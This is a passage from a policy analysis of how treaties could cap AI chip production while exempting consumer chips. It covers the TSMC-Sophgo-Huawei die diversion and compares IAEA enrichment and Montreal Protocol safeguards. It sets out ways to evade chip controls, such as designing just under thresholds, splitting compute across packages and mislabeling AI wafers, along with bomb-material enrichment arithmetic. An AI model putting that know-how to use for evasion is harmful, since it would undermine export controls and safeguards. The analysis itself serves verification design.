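The reports that fabs file on authorized designers are even slower. They list the products and quantities sold in each quarter, and fabs have 30 days after the quarter ends to submit them. A chip sold on the first day of a quarter may therefore not appear in a report for four months. With ten weeks of production before the sale, the government could learn about the chip more than six months after work on its wafer began. That delay is acceptable for spotting a suspicious customer but much too long for warning of a breakout.

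Letting fabs vouch for their own work also creates a conflict of interest. The US government accepts this from TSMC because the company risks heavy penalties if it misreports. A state-owned fab in a country preparing to break an agreement would not fear such penalties, so a treaty would need packaging inspectors from outside the country.

### Designing just under the limit

A limit of 30 billion transistors leaves enough room for a useful AI chip. The H100 has about 198 points of TPP per billion transistors, and the B200 about 173. At these ratios, a chip with 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of 5,000 to 5,700, above the US restriction threshold of 4,800. A real chip might do worse, because the circuits that connect it to memory and to other chips don't shrink in proportion. But Groq's accelerator reached a TPP of 6,000 with 27 billion transistors, on an older process that didn't use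 EUV.

Small accelerators wouldn't waste much scanner time either. If performance is proportional to transistor count, a wafer of 29-billion-transistor dies provides about as much computing power as a wafer of large ones. Smaller dies also have better yields. The added cost comes after the wafers are made, because the buyer needs nearly three chips to match one H100, and more packages, boards and network connections to make them work together.

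The rule partly guards against AI chips being passed off as ordinary ones. A chip that meets the transistor limit is no longer presumed to be restricted, but its performance can still make it so. A 29-billion-transistor chip with a TPP of 5,000 is restricted, and a fab that learns of its real performance can't ship it as an ordinary chip. The fab also has to vet authorized designers with a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether the customer lacks a website, has ordered more chips than a company of its size would need, or is paying too much. These questions can expose a shell company, but they wouldn't help against a well-known phone company whose government had told it to order AI chips.

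Companies design chips to stay under performance limits too. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its 2022 limits a year later because it had learned that chips they didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Nvidia later sold a version of the RTX 5090 in China, the RTX 5090 D, whose advertised AI speed works out to a TPP of 4,750. It uses the same 92-billion-transistor die as the full version, since slowing a finished chip doesn't change its transistor count.

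Whether a rule counts disabled performance matters more for a production cap than for an export rule. An exporter can reasonably sell a chip with some of its performance permanently disabled. But if a production cap exempted chips by their performance at delivery, a fab could print full AI dies, slow them down and count them as consumer products. If the limits were only in software, a country could remove them after leaving the agreement. The exemption would have to be based on a die's performance with all limits removed.

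### Joining chips after the sale

The rule counts the transistors on all the dies in a package, but it doesn't add them up across packages. If a company puts four packages with 29 billion transistors each on one circuit board, the board has 116 billion transistors, more than an H100, but each package is still under the rule's limit. The company doesn't need to open the packages and combine the bare dies, which would be difficult and would damage some of them, because AI data centers already spread their work over thousands of separate packages.

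The rule does stop a simpler version, in which the fab sells bare dies to an unapproved designer. In that case, no fab or approved packaging company has vouched for the final product, so the presumption still applies. Moolenaar's letter dealt with this route because a Chinese design firm had used it to obtain dies for Huawei.

For finished packages, the second performance limit also restricts small, efficient AI chips with a TPP well below 4,800. A data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 must be larger than about 270 square millimeters (1,600 divided by 5.92) to avoid restriction. Designers can still avoid this limit by keeping each chip's TPP below 1,600. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,590 each would nominally match an H100, though they would lose some of that performance passing data between them.

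The government has begun to add up computing power at data centers instead. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule limits remote access by Chinese companies to a combined TPP of 12 million, about 760 H100s. The limit also covers data centers that operate as one over a network, so splitting the computing power among many buildings doesn't avoid it. But the total includes only chips that are already restricted, so a data center could use any number of smaller, unrestricted chips without coming closer to the limit.

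### AI chips without HBM

Most large accelerators have HBM and phone chips don't, but the rule makes limited use of this difference. A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors passes whether or not it has HBM. HBM matters only from 2027, when chips without it get the higher limits.

Those higher limits give consumer chips room to grow, but they also exempt some AI chips. Nvidia's L4, which data centers use to run AI models, has 36 billion transistors and ordinary graphics memory. A similar chip from an unknown company would be over the transistor limit in 2027 but under it from 2029. The US government restricts the L4 because, although its TPP of about 1,900 is well below 4,800, its die is small enough to put it over the density limit.

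Groq's accelerator avoids HBM by keeping data in memory on the processor die. Each die can hold only a small amount, so running a large model takes many chips, but each one passes the transistor test in any year. A treaty that denied the exemption to every chip packaged with HBM would still need another test for accelerators that use ordinary memory or only on-die memory.

### Testing samples in a laboratory

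Another US rule checks performance directly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of some Nvidia and AMD accelerators to China case by case, after previously tending to refuse them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes per second with its memory. Before export, a laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples in the country to confirm what the chips can do. The laboratory chooses the samples, and no company based in China or another embargoed country may control it.

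The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China, and the laboratory can test it there. An agreement on consumer chips would need another point for testing, such as sampling at the packaging plant, because sending hundreds of millions of phone processors through one country would be cumbersome.

Random samples can find a small number of wrongly declared chips. If a share f of a shipment is not what the maker declared, and the laboratory tests n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is

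P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips in a shipment were wrongly declared, testing 100 chips would find at least one of them 63% of the time, and testing 300 would do so 95% of the time. But these odds apply only if the wrongly declared chips are in the shipment, and a fab that secretly printed accelerators on its phone line would have no reason to send them to the laboratory among the phone chips. Testing samples can confirm that the exempt chips are phone chips, but inspectors would need the fab's wafer records to learn whether it had made anything else.

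The January rule also limits volume. A maker may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States, so a company that sold a million chips in the United States could sell up to 500,000 to China. This limit rises with US sales and doesn't set a ceiling on the total, as a production cap would have to. A fixed limit on chips or wafers would be easier to enforce because inspectors wouldn't have to track sales in two countries.

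A tariff that President Trump announced the same month separates consumers from data centers in another way. Pillsbury explains that the 25% tariff covers chips within two narrow ranges of performance and memory speed, which fit Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It exempts chips for gaming, personal computers, other consumer electronics and US data centers, so in practice it falls mainly on chips bound for China. The ranges are so narrow that they in effect single out two products, and a small change to either design could take it outside them. The exemptions depend on what the importer will do with the chip, which nobody can tell by inspecting it.

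One condition for the China sales addresses a problem similar to that of exempt scanner time. The exporter must certify that no foundry capacity for similar or better chips for US customers will be diverted to the chips it sends to China. The US government thus already treats foundry capacity as something a company can move from one product to another. But Nvidia and AMD don't run the fabs that make these chips, so they would have to ask TSMC what its lines would otherwise have produced.

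## The TSMC-made chips that reached Huawei through another customer

The US government wrote the foundry rule in response to one case. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and the dies were later found in Huawei's Ascend accelerators. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. No regulator noticed while the wafers were in production, and the case was discovered only when a laboratory took apart a finished accelerator.

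### From the orders to the investigation

Sophgo bought about $500 million of wafers and ordered them as if for its own products, according to the House Select Committee on China. Sophgo wasn't on a US restricted list at the time, as Clarke noted in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. In such a teardown, a laboratory removes the packaging, photographs the dies and measures their smallest structures, which differ between manufacturers. TSMC told the US government about the finding and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied ever having done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

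In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping 7-nanometer and more advanced chips to China if they could be used for AI, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei. It added 16 companies to the list that month, partly because they posed a "risk of diversion to Huawei" (quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*). In May the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

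TSMC said in April 2025 that it was cooperating with the department and hadn't supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. The claim about supply can be literally true even if Huawei received every die, because TSMC's customer was Sophgo.

Reuters' sources said the fine could be $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* says TSMC "is being fined" that amount. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable. But in an August 2026 letter, the committee still called the $1 billion a potential penalty, so the case was apparently unresolved 22 months after the teardown.

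Even the full $1 billion would equal about two days of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In the closest precedent, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for shipping over $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. That was about 27% of the drives' value, and the same ratio would cost TSMC about $135 million.

### How many dies Huawei received

CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei had acquired more than 2 million TSMC-made Ascend 910B dies, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* finds several inaccuracies in the CSIS report but accepts that Huawei was stockpiling.

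Other estimates are higher. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives more than 2.9 million dies. These two figures are close enough that they may come from the same source. The House committee's letter of December 2025 repeats "nearly three million," while the Senate Banking Committee published a more cautious "potentially millions."

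The $500 million doesn't show which estimate is right. At roughly $10,000 for a 7-nanometer wafer, a commonly reported price, it would buy about 50,000 wafers. Huawei would then have received 58 dies per wafer on the higher estimate and 40 on the lower one. Published sizes for the main Ascend dies run from about 460 to 670 square millimeters, so roughly 80 to 120 fit on a wafer, and both estimates are plausible once defective dies are subtracted.

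On either estimate, a tiny part of TSMC's business produced a large amount of computing power. Sophgo's $500 million was about 0.3% of TSMC's revenue for 2023 and 2024. The lowest commonly published speed for the 910B gives it a TPP of about 5,100, roughly a third of an Nvidia H100's. On paper, the dies would therefore match about 650,000 to 940,000 H100s, before any losses in packaging. A cap on EUV scanner time might not have covered any of these dies, because TSMC's original 7-nanometer process doesn't use EUV.

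The teardown also came too late to stop Huawei from building accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Of the 2025 units, 653,000 would be 910Cs, with two dies each. That comes to about 2 million dies over the two years. Some came from SMIC, China's largest foundry, but a stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies could have covered them all. Cutting off Sophgo ended the supply of new wafers, but Huawei still had enough dies to continue production for at least another year.

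HBM could have been a tighter limit. CSIS thought Huawei had probably stockpiled it too, because news of a planned US ban leaked in August 2024 and the ban took effect only in December. TechInsights later found Samsung and SK Hynix parts in the 910C.

### What TSMC could have known

Sophgo's order wouldn't have looked strange at first, because Sophgo was an AI chip developer with ties to Bitmain, which made cryptocurrency-mining machines and had bought large numbers of chips from TSMC. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *US takes a close look at TSMC and Huawei* said it would be surprising if TSMC had knowingly supplied Huawei. TSMC had a lot to lose because it was due to receive $6.6 billion from the US government for its Arizona fabs.

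TSMC had to check the chip as well as the customer's name, because US rules also required a license to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Under the first version of those rules, from October 2022, a fast chip didn't need a license if its links to other chips were slow enough. Nvidia therefore cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. For most of 2023, TSMC might have been allowed to make a chip as fast as the 910B for a Chinese customer that wasn't acting for Huawei, depending on the chip's link speed.

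That changed in November 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its link speed. From then on, an accurate datasheet for a chip like the 910B would have shown that TSMC needed a license to supply it to Sophgo, even if Sophgo had no connection with Huawei.

Sophgo may have given TSMC an inaccurate declaration. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) says the Bureau of Industry and Security was concerned that some designers had misrepresented the performance and intended use of their chips. A dishonest customer could have claimed the 2023 rule's exemption for consumer chips by understating a chip's speed and misstating its purpose. Sophgo's declarations aren't public, so it's unclear whether the company lied about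 anything besides who the customer was.

TSMC had better evidence in the design file, which shows the size of the die and the arrangement of its circuits. An AI accelerator typically has many identical blocks of arithmetic circuits and, if it uses HBM, wide memory connections along its edges. A phone processor is smaller and combines many kinds of blocks, such as those for graphics and the camera. However, a chip's speed is hard to work out from the design file, and the contract may have limited what TSMC could do with the file.

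A die of 460 to 670 square millimeters has room for roughly 41 to 60 billion transistors at about 90 million per square millimeter, which is typical of the densest 7-nanometer circuits. Sophgo's die may have been above or below the 50-billion mark in the bureau's earlier guidance, but it would have been well over the 30-billion limit in the 2025 rule.

The size of the orders was a less obvious warning sign at first, since 50,000 wafers over two years is very little for TSMC. But it was a lot for Sophgo, because that many wafers held two to three million AI dies, four to six times the number of Ascend units that Huawei, a far larger company, shipped in 2024. TSMC could have asked which data centers were buying so many Sophgo accelerators.

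TSMC would have learned the most about the dies' final use by packaging them, but it apparently didn't, since the House committee describes the route as the export of unpackaged dies. Whoever packaged them could see that they were going into a processor with HBM, and probably whose name was on it. TSMC would have known where it sent the dies, but a shipping address doesn't identify the final product.

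### Whether a reviewer could have caught it

There is a good case that TSMC could have stopped this before volume production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei. Heim argued that TSMC shouldn't have made the chip for any company headquartered in China, because it was clearly designed for AI and was at high risk of being diverted to Huawei.

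In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also announced new warning signs and checks to help foundries identify restricted designs. The same round of rules extended controls to Chinese designers that used US design software. The Congressional Research Service notes that observers saw this as an attempt to stop those designers from sending advanced designs to foundries in places like Taiwan.

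A reviewer would have had enough time to compare a chip's design with the old Ascend layout in the 20 weeks or more between tape-out and the first volume wafers. Checking every large, advanced die for a Chinese customer would have been a modest job, because only a small fraction of TSMC's products can have been dies of that kind.

However, the match was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. TechInsights knew it was looking at a Huawei product, while a TSMC engineer would have needed a reason to compare Sophgo's file with a former customer's, and foundries promise to keep such files confidential. The law also put only limited pressure on foundries to check. They must follow up on warning signs, but the Congressional Research Service points out that a "knowledge" standard limits their liability for how customers use the chips.

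A reviewer who had both layouts and was told to compare them would probably have caught this design. A reviewer might not catch the next one as easily, because a company could design a new accelerator that resembles nothing the foundry has made before. The reviewer would then have to recognize it as an AI chip without knowing whose it was.

### A false customer or a false product

Exempting consumer chips requires recognizing AI chips, which is easier than finding out who will receive them. The known deception was about who would receive the dies. Even if Sophgo also understated their performance, there is no public sign that it passed them off as phone processors. No one can tell from a layout who will eventually own a chip, but a large die full of identical arithmetic blocks is hard to explain as a phone processor. Someone trying to pass off AI chips as consumer chips would have a weaker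 cover story than Sophgo had.

This assumes that the reviewer sees the real file. TSMC's customer seems to have deceived it, whereas a fab diverting exempt capacity on its government's orders would take part in the deception, and could show a reviewer a real phone design while printing something else. No inspector was present at TSMC, so we can't tell from this case how often one would have noticed. That would depend on the inspection powers in the agreement.

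Without inspection, a fab can print a restricted design for a long time undetected. At least nine months, and possibly as many as 21, passed between Sophgo's first orders in 2023 and the teardown. TechInsights also needed an Ascend processor to take apart. SemiAnalysis reports that the US government, TechInsights and others obtained several 910Bs and 910Cs, all of which contained TSMC dies. If a government kept its accelerators inside guarded data centers, a laboratory might never get one to examine.

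Under its November 2026 rule, the United States no longer lets fabs rely on a customer's specifications to judge a chip's performance, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. TSMC reportedly responded by holding back shipments to Chinese designers. The rule covers chips for phones, televisions and cars made on 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which are about a decade old. A check meant for AI chips has thus begun to disrupt the supply of consumer chips, which an exemption is supposed to prevent.

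## Exemptions at uranium enrichment and chemical plants

Nobody outside TSMC checked its wafers while it made Sophgo's dies. Older agreements on uranium and ozone-depleting chemicals give some idea of what outside checks can achieve, because they cover plants that can make either a permitted product or a forbidden one. Nuclear agreements let countries enrich uranium for power stations but not for bombs. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans certain chemicals but lets factories keep making them as ingredients for other products.

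### How close reactor fuel is to bomb material

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that releases energy in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 2–5% uranium-235, while bomb makers want about 90%. A modern enrichment plant can produce either with the same centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed. Each centrifuge separates the two isotopes only slightly, so the plant connects many of them in a cascade, where each stage enriches the gas a little more.

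Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Whitaker (2019), in *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a training manual for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the formula:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F is the uranium fed in, P the enriched product and T the depleted leftovers, or tails, all in kilograms. The lowercase letters are the share of uranium-235 in each. V is a "value" that the physicist Paul Dirac introduced in 1941, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*. It has no physical meaning of its own, but the gain in value between input and output is proportional to the number of centrifuges needed.

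Two-thirds of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90%, for bombs, is done by the time it reaches 4%, the level used for fuel, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is gone by then. With tails of 0.3%, 1 kilogram of 90% material takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 units of work. Enriching those 218 kilograms to 4% takes 128 of the 193 units and leaves 24 kilograms. One kilogram of 4% fuel takes only 9 kilograms of natural uranium and about 5.3 units, so comparing the two per kilogram makes bomb material look much further from fuel than it is.

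The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as its rough measure of what a country needs for one bomb. Producing that amount at 90% enrichment takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work from natural uranium, but only 1,800 from fuel already enriched to 4%. The smallest plant in Whitaker's list, in Brazil, had a capacity of 100,000 units a year in 2015, so it would need about 20 days from natural uranium or a week from fuel. The Dutch plant at Almelo, with a capacity of 5.3 million units a year, would need nine hours from natural uranium or three from fuel. These are lower limits, since the operator would first have to reconnect the cascades or run the gas through them several times. But a centrifuge cascade reaches steady production in about an hour, while a chip fab needs ten weeks to finish its first wafer.

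### Keeping a civil plant civil

IAEA inspectors start by checking an enrichment plant's design. A country has to send the agency preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build the plant, and inspectors later walk through the plant with the drawings, looking for pipes and valves that aren't on them. They re-examine the design at least once a year. At newer plants they also record the pipework in three dimensions with a laser scanner, according to Durst, McGinnis and colleagues' *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (2009).

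Inspectors also keep accounts of the uranium. The product and tails together must contain as much uranium, and as much uranium-235, as the feed. Inspectors weigh the steel uranium cylinders, measure enrichment through the cylinder walls with gamma-ray detectors, and send samples to laboratories. The IAEA wants all of the flow to be available for checking and verifies at least 20% of it, chosen at random, according to its *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*. If the unexplained difference approaches 75 kilograms of uranium-235, inspectors may check more cylinders and look for uranium stuck in the equipment.

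At some plants, inspectors also compare the separative work implied by the declared output with the plant's capacity. This is the closest nuclear equivalent to metering scanner time, but it is far too coarse to detect the work needed for a single bomb. The 5,400 separative work units needed for 25 kilograms of uranium-235 are about 0.1% of the Almelo plant's annual capacity.

So inspectors also have to go into the centrifuge halls. Durst and colleagues put the number of unannounced visits at 4 to 14 a year, and inspectors typically get access within two hours of giving notice. They look for extra points where someone could feed in or withdraw gas, and for cascades that the operator has connected in series to reach higher enrichment. They can also point a detector at the pipes.

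Since 1996, inspectors have swabbed surfaces in the halls, and laboratories have examined the swabs for tiny particles of uranium. If a particle is enriched above the declared level, the operator has to explain it, even if the material left the plant long ago. The swabs matter because the agency aims to detect 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month. The average gap between visits is just under four weeks at 14 visits a year, but three months at four visits a year.

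### How inspectors got into the centrifuge halls

Centrifuge designs are valuable commercial secrets, and they could help another country build a bomb. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that the operators at Almelo refused to let inspectors in during the early years. Inspectors could stay outside and count cylinders, but then they couldn't assure anyone that the plant wasn't enriching uranium further than it declared. Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disagreements delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

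In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology began negotiating with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. The six were the United States, Japan, Australia, and the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco: the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands. Even the Urenco partners struggled to agree. By late 1981, according to Walker, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal for Almelo.

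The project concluded in February 1983 that inspectors should be able to enter the halls without warning, but only a limited number of times a year. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes this as the best solution the group found after two and a half years of study. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, inspectors in the halls would use a yes-or-no test of whether the gas was below 20% enrichment, the boundary between low and highly enriched uranium. The same rules would apply to every technology holder, so none would have to reveal more than its competitors.

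The compromise works because inspectors only need to check the gas and the pipes. The secret parts, the spinning rotor and its bearings, sit inside a closed casing. Reference photographs of the halls stay at the plant, in a cabinet sealed by both the agency and the government. Operators can also cover sensitive equipment where keeping inspectors out of an area isn't enough to protect it.

Secrecy still limits the inspections. Durst and colleagues report that operators and governments generally don't allow video cameras in the halls and seldom let inspectors take gas samples in them. The IAEA acknowledges weaknesses in the 1983 approach and warns that some plants could turn low-enriched uranium into highly enriched uranium faster than inspectors used to assume. It has since added unannounced inspections elsewhere in the plant and instruments that measure flow and enrichment in the pipes.

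Inspection also can't prevent a use that the agreement permits. In July 2026, the British government asked Urenco to support its military enrichment program, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The treaty behind Urenco keeps its British plant under safeguards, but the United Kingdom could legally withdraw military material from those safeguards because it is a recognized nuclear-weapon state. The panel expects Urenco's other partners to be the bigger obstacle. Shared ownership can restrain a government that inspectors couldn't stop, but the companies that run EUV fabs have no similar arrangement.

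### The ozone treaty's exemption for ingredients

The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. It limits production, but it defines the term narrowly:

Controlled production = total production − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

A feedstock is a chemical that a factory uses up in making another one. The exemption makes sense because a molecule that has been converted into another never reaches the ozone layer. For example, countries are phasing out the refrigerant HCFC-22, but factories also use it to make the nonstick plastic PTFE. Carbon tetrachloride is also legal as a feedstock, and factories can make CFC-11 from it.

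An inspector cannot tell whether carbon tetrachloride is exempt by examining the tank, so the inspector has to trace the chemical to its final use. A chip agreement that exempted gaming processors based on their intended use would have the same problem.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, has urged governments to limit the feedstock exemption and improve verification. The group is also worried about developing countries' accounts for HCFCs, the family that includes HCFC-22, because production has exceeded consumption every year since 2014 (*EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2025). Stocks and exports could explain some of the gap, but regulators can at least use it to decide where to investigate.

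Some chemical plants are even more like a chip fab. A "swing" plant can make either CFCs or HCFC-22, because both come from reacting hydrogen fluoride with a chlorine compound in similar equipment. To switch from CFC-11 to HCFC-22, the operator replaces the carbon tetrachloride feed with chloroform and adjusts the reaction and purification steps.

HCFC-22 plants also produce an unwanted gas, HFC-23, and swing plants tend to produce more of it because their design is a compromise. Carbon Market Watch (2010) quotes the Protocol's expert panel as expecting an HFC-23 rate of about 3–4% from swing plants, the upper end of the normal range. Switching a chip line between phone and AI chips has almost no comparable drawback, since foundries develop their processes to suit many designs.

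### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The Protocol banned nearly all CFC-11 production worldwide from 2010. Old insulating foam still leaks the gas, but those emissions should have fallen slowly as the foam aged. Around 2013, measuring stations began to show that CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than before, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

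Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) concluded in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Countries had reported almost no production, so someone was probably making the gas illegally. The measurements suggested that the source was somewhere in eastern Asia. According to MIT, the network had originally put its stations far from factories to measure the world's total, which made it hard to find a source.

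Stations in South Korea and Japan could narrow down the source of the emissions because they recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind came from particular industrial regions. Scientists used weather models to work out where the air had been. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of additional emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase. A later analysis by US government scientists found rising emissions from two other parts of Asia, according to ENN's *Two additional regions of Asia were sources of banned ozone-destroying chemicals*.

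Air measurements couldn't show who was using CFC-11, but the Environmental Investigation Agency investigated on the ground and uncovered large-scale illegal use by Chinese foam makers. Governments recorded their "serious concern" in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* and asked the Protocol's scientific and technical panels to investigate. By 2019, scientists had preliminary evidence that emissions were falling globally and from eastern China, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA briefing to OEWG43* (2021) confirmed that CFC-11 levels in the atmosphere were falling again, but noted that nobody knew exactly how much had escaped or how much remained in foam.

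Monitoring detected the extra emissions, but the finding was published about six years after they began, and locating the main source took another year. The CFC-11 could have come from a swing plant or a small improvised workshop, and the public evidence doesn't settle which. The case is therefore better evidence about detection than about how often operators misuse flexible plants.

Measuring the air also can't always show why emissions are higher than reported. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Chemical Nightmare* reports that scientists estimated 17,200 tonnes of emissions in 2019 of HFC-23, an unwanted gas from HCFC-22 plants, against the 2,200 they expected from countries' reports. The measurements prove that the reports were badly wrong, but not whether some factories released gas that they should have destroyed or made HCFC-22 without reporting it. At a by-product rate of 3%,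 the extra 15,000 tonnes would correspond to about 500,000 tonnes of HCFC-22.

### What would work at a chip fab

A detector can measure uranium's enrichment level through the wall of a pipe, and measuring stations in other countries can pick up CFC-11 that drifts to them. A chip's physical design is just as hard to disguise from someone who has the chip under a microscope, but it can't be detected from a distance. A fab that makes accelerators uses much the same power, gases and water as one that makes phone processors on the same process. To tell which it makes, somebody has to enter the fab or get hold of a chip, as TechInsights did with Huawei's.

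| Safeguard | At uranium or chemical plants | At a chip fab |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the plant's design | Reveals new pipes and reconnected cascades | Works for counting scanners and noticing conversions, but a change of masks leaves the machines as they were |
| Material balance | Reveals missing uranium | Works for finding missing wafers, but a wafer counts the same whichever chip is on it |
| Unannounced visits | Catch misuse while it is going on | Work better than at enrichment plants, because wafers stay in the line for weeks |
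| Yes-or-no test | Shows whether uranium is below 20% enrichment | Possible with die size, though chiplets weaken it |
| Swabs | Reveal past production | No equivalent, because a scanner keeps no physical trace of what it printed |
| Atmospheric monitoring | Reveals unreported production from abroad | No equivalent |

Inspectors who visited a chip plant on 14 random days a year would have a 95% chance of being there at least once during the ten weeks a given lot spends in production, though they would still have to identify the lot. With the same number of visits to an enrichment plant, they would have only a 24% chance of being there during a week of illegal enrichment.

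Chip inspectors can also tolerate much larger errors than enrichment inspectors can. In a big enrichment plant, 0.1% of a year's enrichment work is enough for a bomb. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026, 0.1% of TSMC's N3 wafers is about 1,100 wafers, enough for roughly 6,600 Rubins or 15,000 TPUs. That is very few compared with the estimated 20 million frontier AI chips in the world.

Stockpiles are also less dangerous for chips than for uranium. Enriching uranium to 4% takes two-thirds of the work needed to reach bomb material, so a country can prepare for breakout by storing legal fuel. A half-finished phone wafer can't become an accelerator, though the production line itself and any stored masks and HBM do bring a country closer to breakout.

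Protecting secrets would be harder in a fab. A centrifuge inspector can measure the gas without seeing the rotor, but a chip inspector has to identify the design, which is itself the secret. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that verifying rules on AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if researchers first develop ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. This is encouraging but could be slow. Six countries on good terms took more than a decade to reach the agreement on centrifuge halls, and a cap on AI chips would have to include rivals.

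Baker's review also warns against inspecting only the plants a country declares. The older IAEA system focused on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave the agency broader powers to look elsewhere. A secret fab would be harder to equip than a secret centrifuge plant, as long as the agreement kept track of every scanner ASML has sold.

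## Testing an exemption for consumer chips in an AI agreement

Several proposals for international AI agreements would limit chip production or send inspectors into fabs. Their drafters mostly want to spare ordinary consumers but write little about how a fab that prints both phone and AI chips could prove which it had printed. A fab could label AI wafers as phone wafers, or a company could sell AI chips as consumer products. Customers could reserve more phone-chip capacity than they need, and a government could leave the agreement and switch its phone-chip lines to AI chips.

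### What the proposals cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban large AI training runs and track AI chips. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run it. The draft defines an AI chip as one designed primarily for AI, and lists GPUs and NPUs (circuits specialized for running AI models) among the examples. The definition can also cover hardware designed for another purpose that works well for AI. It is unclear whether consumer chips would count, since a gaming card is a GPU and most new phone processors contain an NPU. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and leave the exact definition to an annex.

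For chips already in use, the proposed agreement avoids having to classify each chip by adding up the computing power of connected chips. Any group with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The computing power limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 253,000, which would take about 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards or more than 250 phones working together. Ordinary consumers would never reach it. The method doesn't help a fab inspector, though, because a die on a wafer isn't yet part of any group.

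Even the threshold for chips in use may eventually affect consumers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. If the threshold had to fall at the same rate, it would be below one H100 after three years, and two RTX 5090s would exceed it. This is one reason they also want to restrict AI research.

The draft would require monitoring of every plant that makes or could make AI chips, starting with fabrication of the processor and the HBM. Member countries could trade other advanced chips among themselves without restriction. Scher and colleagues expect little effect on phones because AI chips are "easily differentiated" by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But the packaging plant attaches the HBM after the processor leaves the fab, so an inspector in the fab would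 have to recognize the AI circuits on the die.

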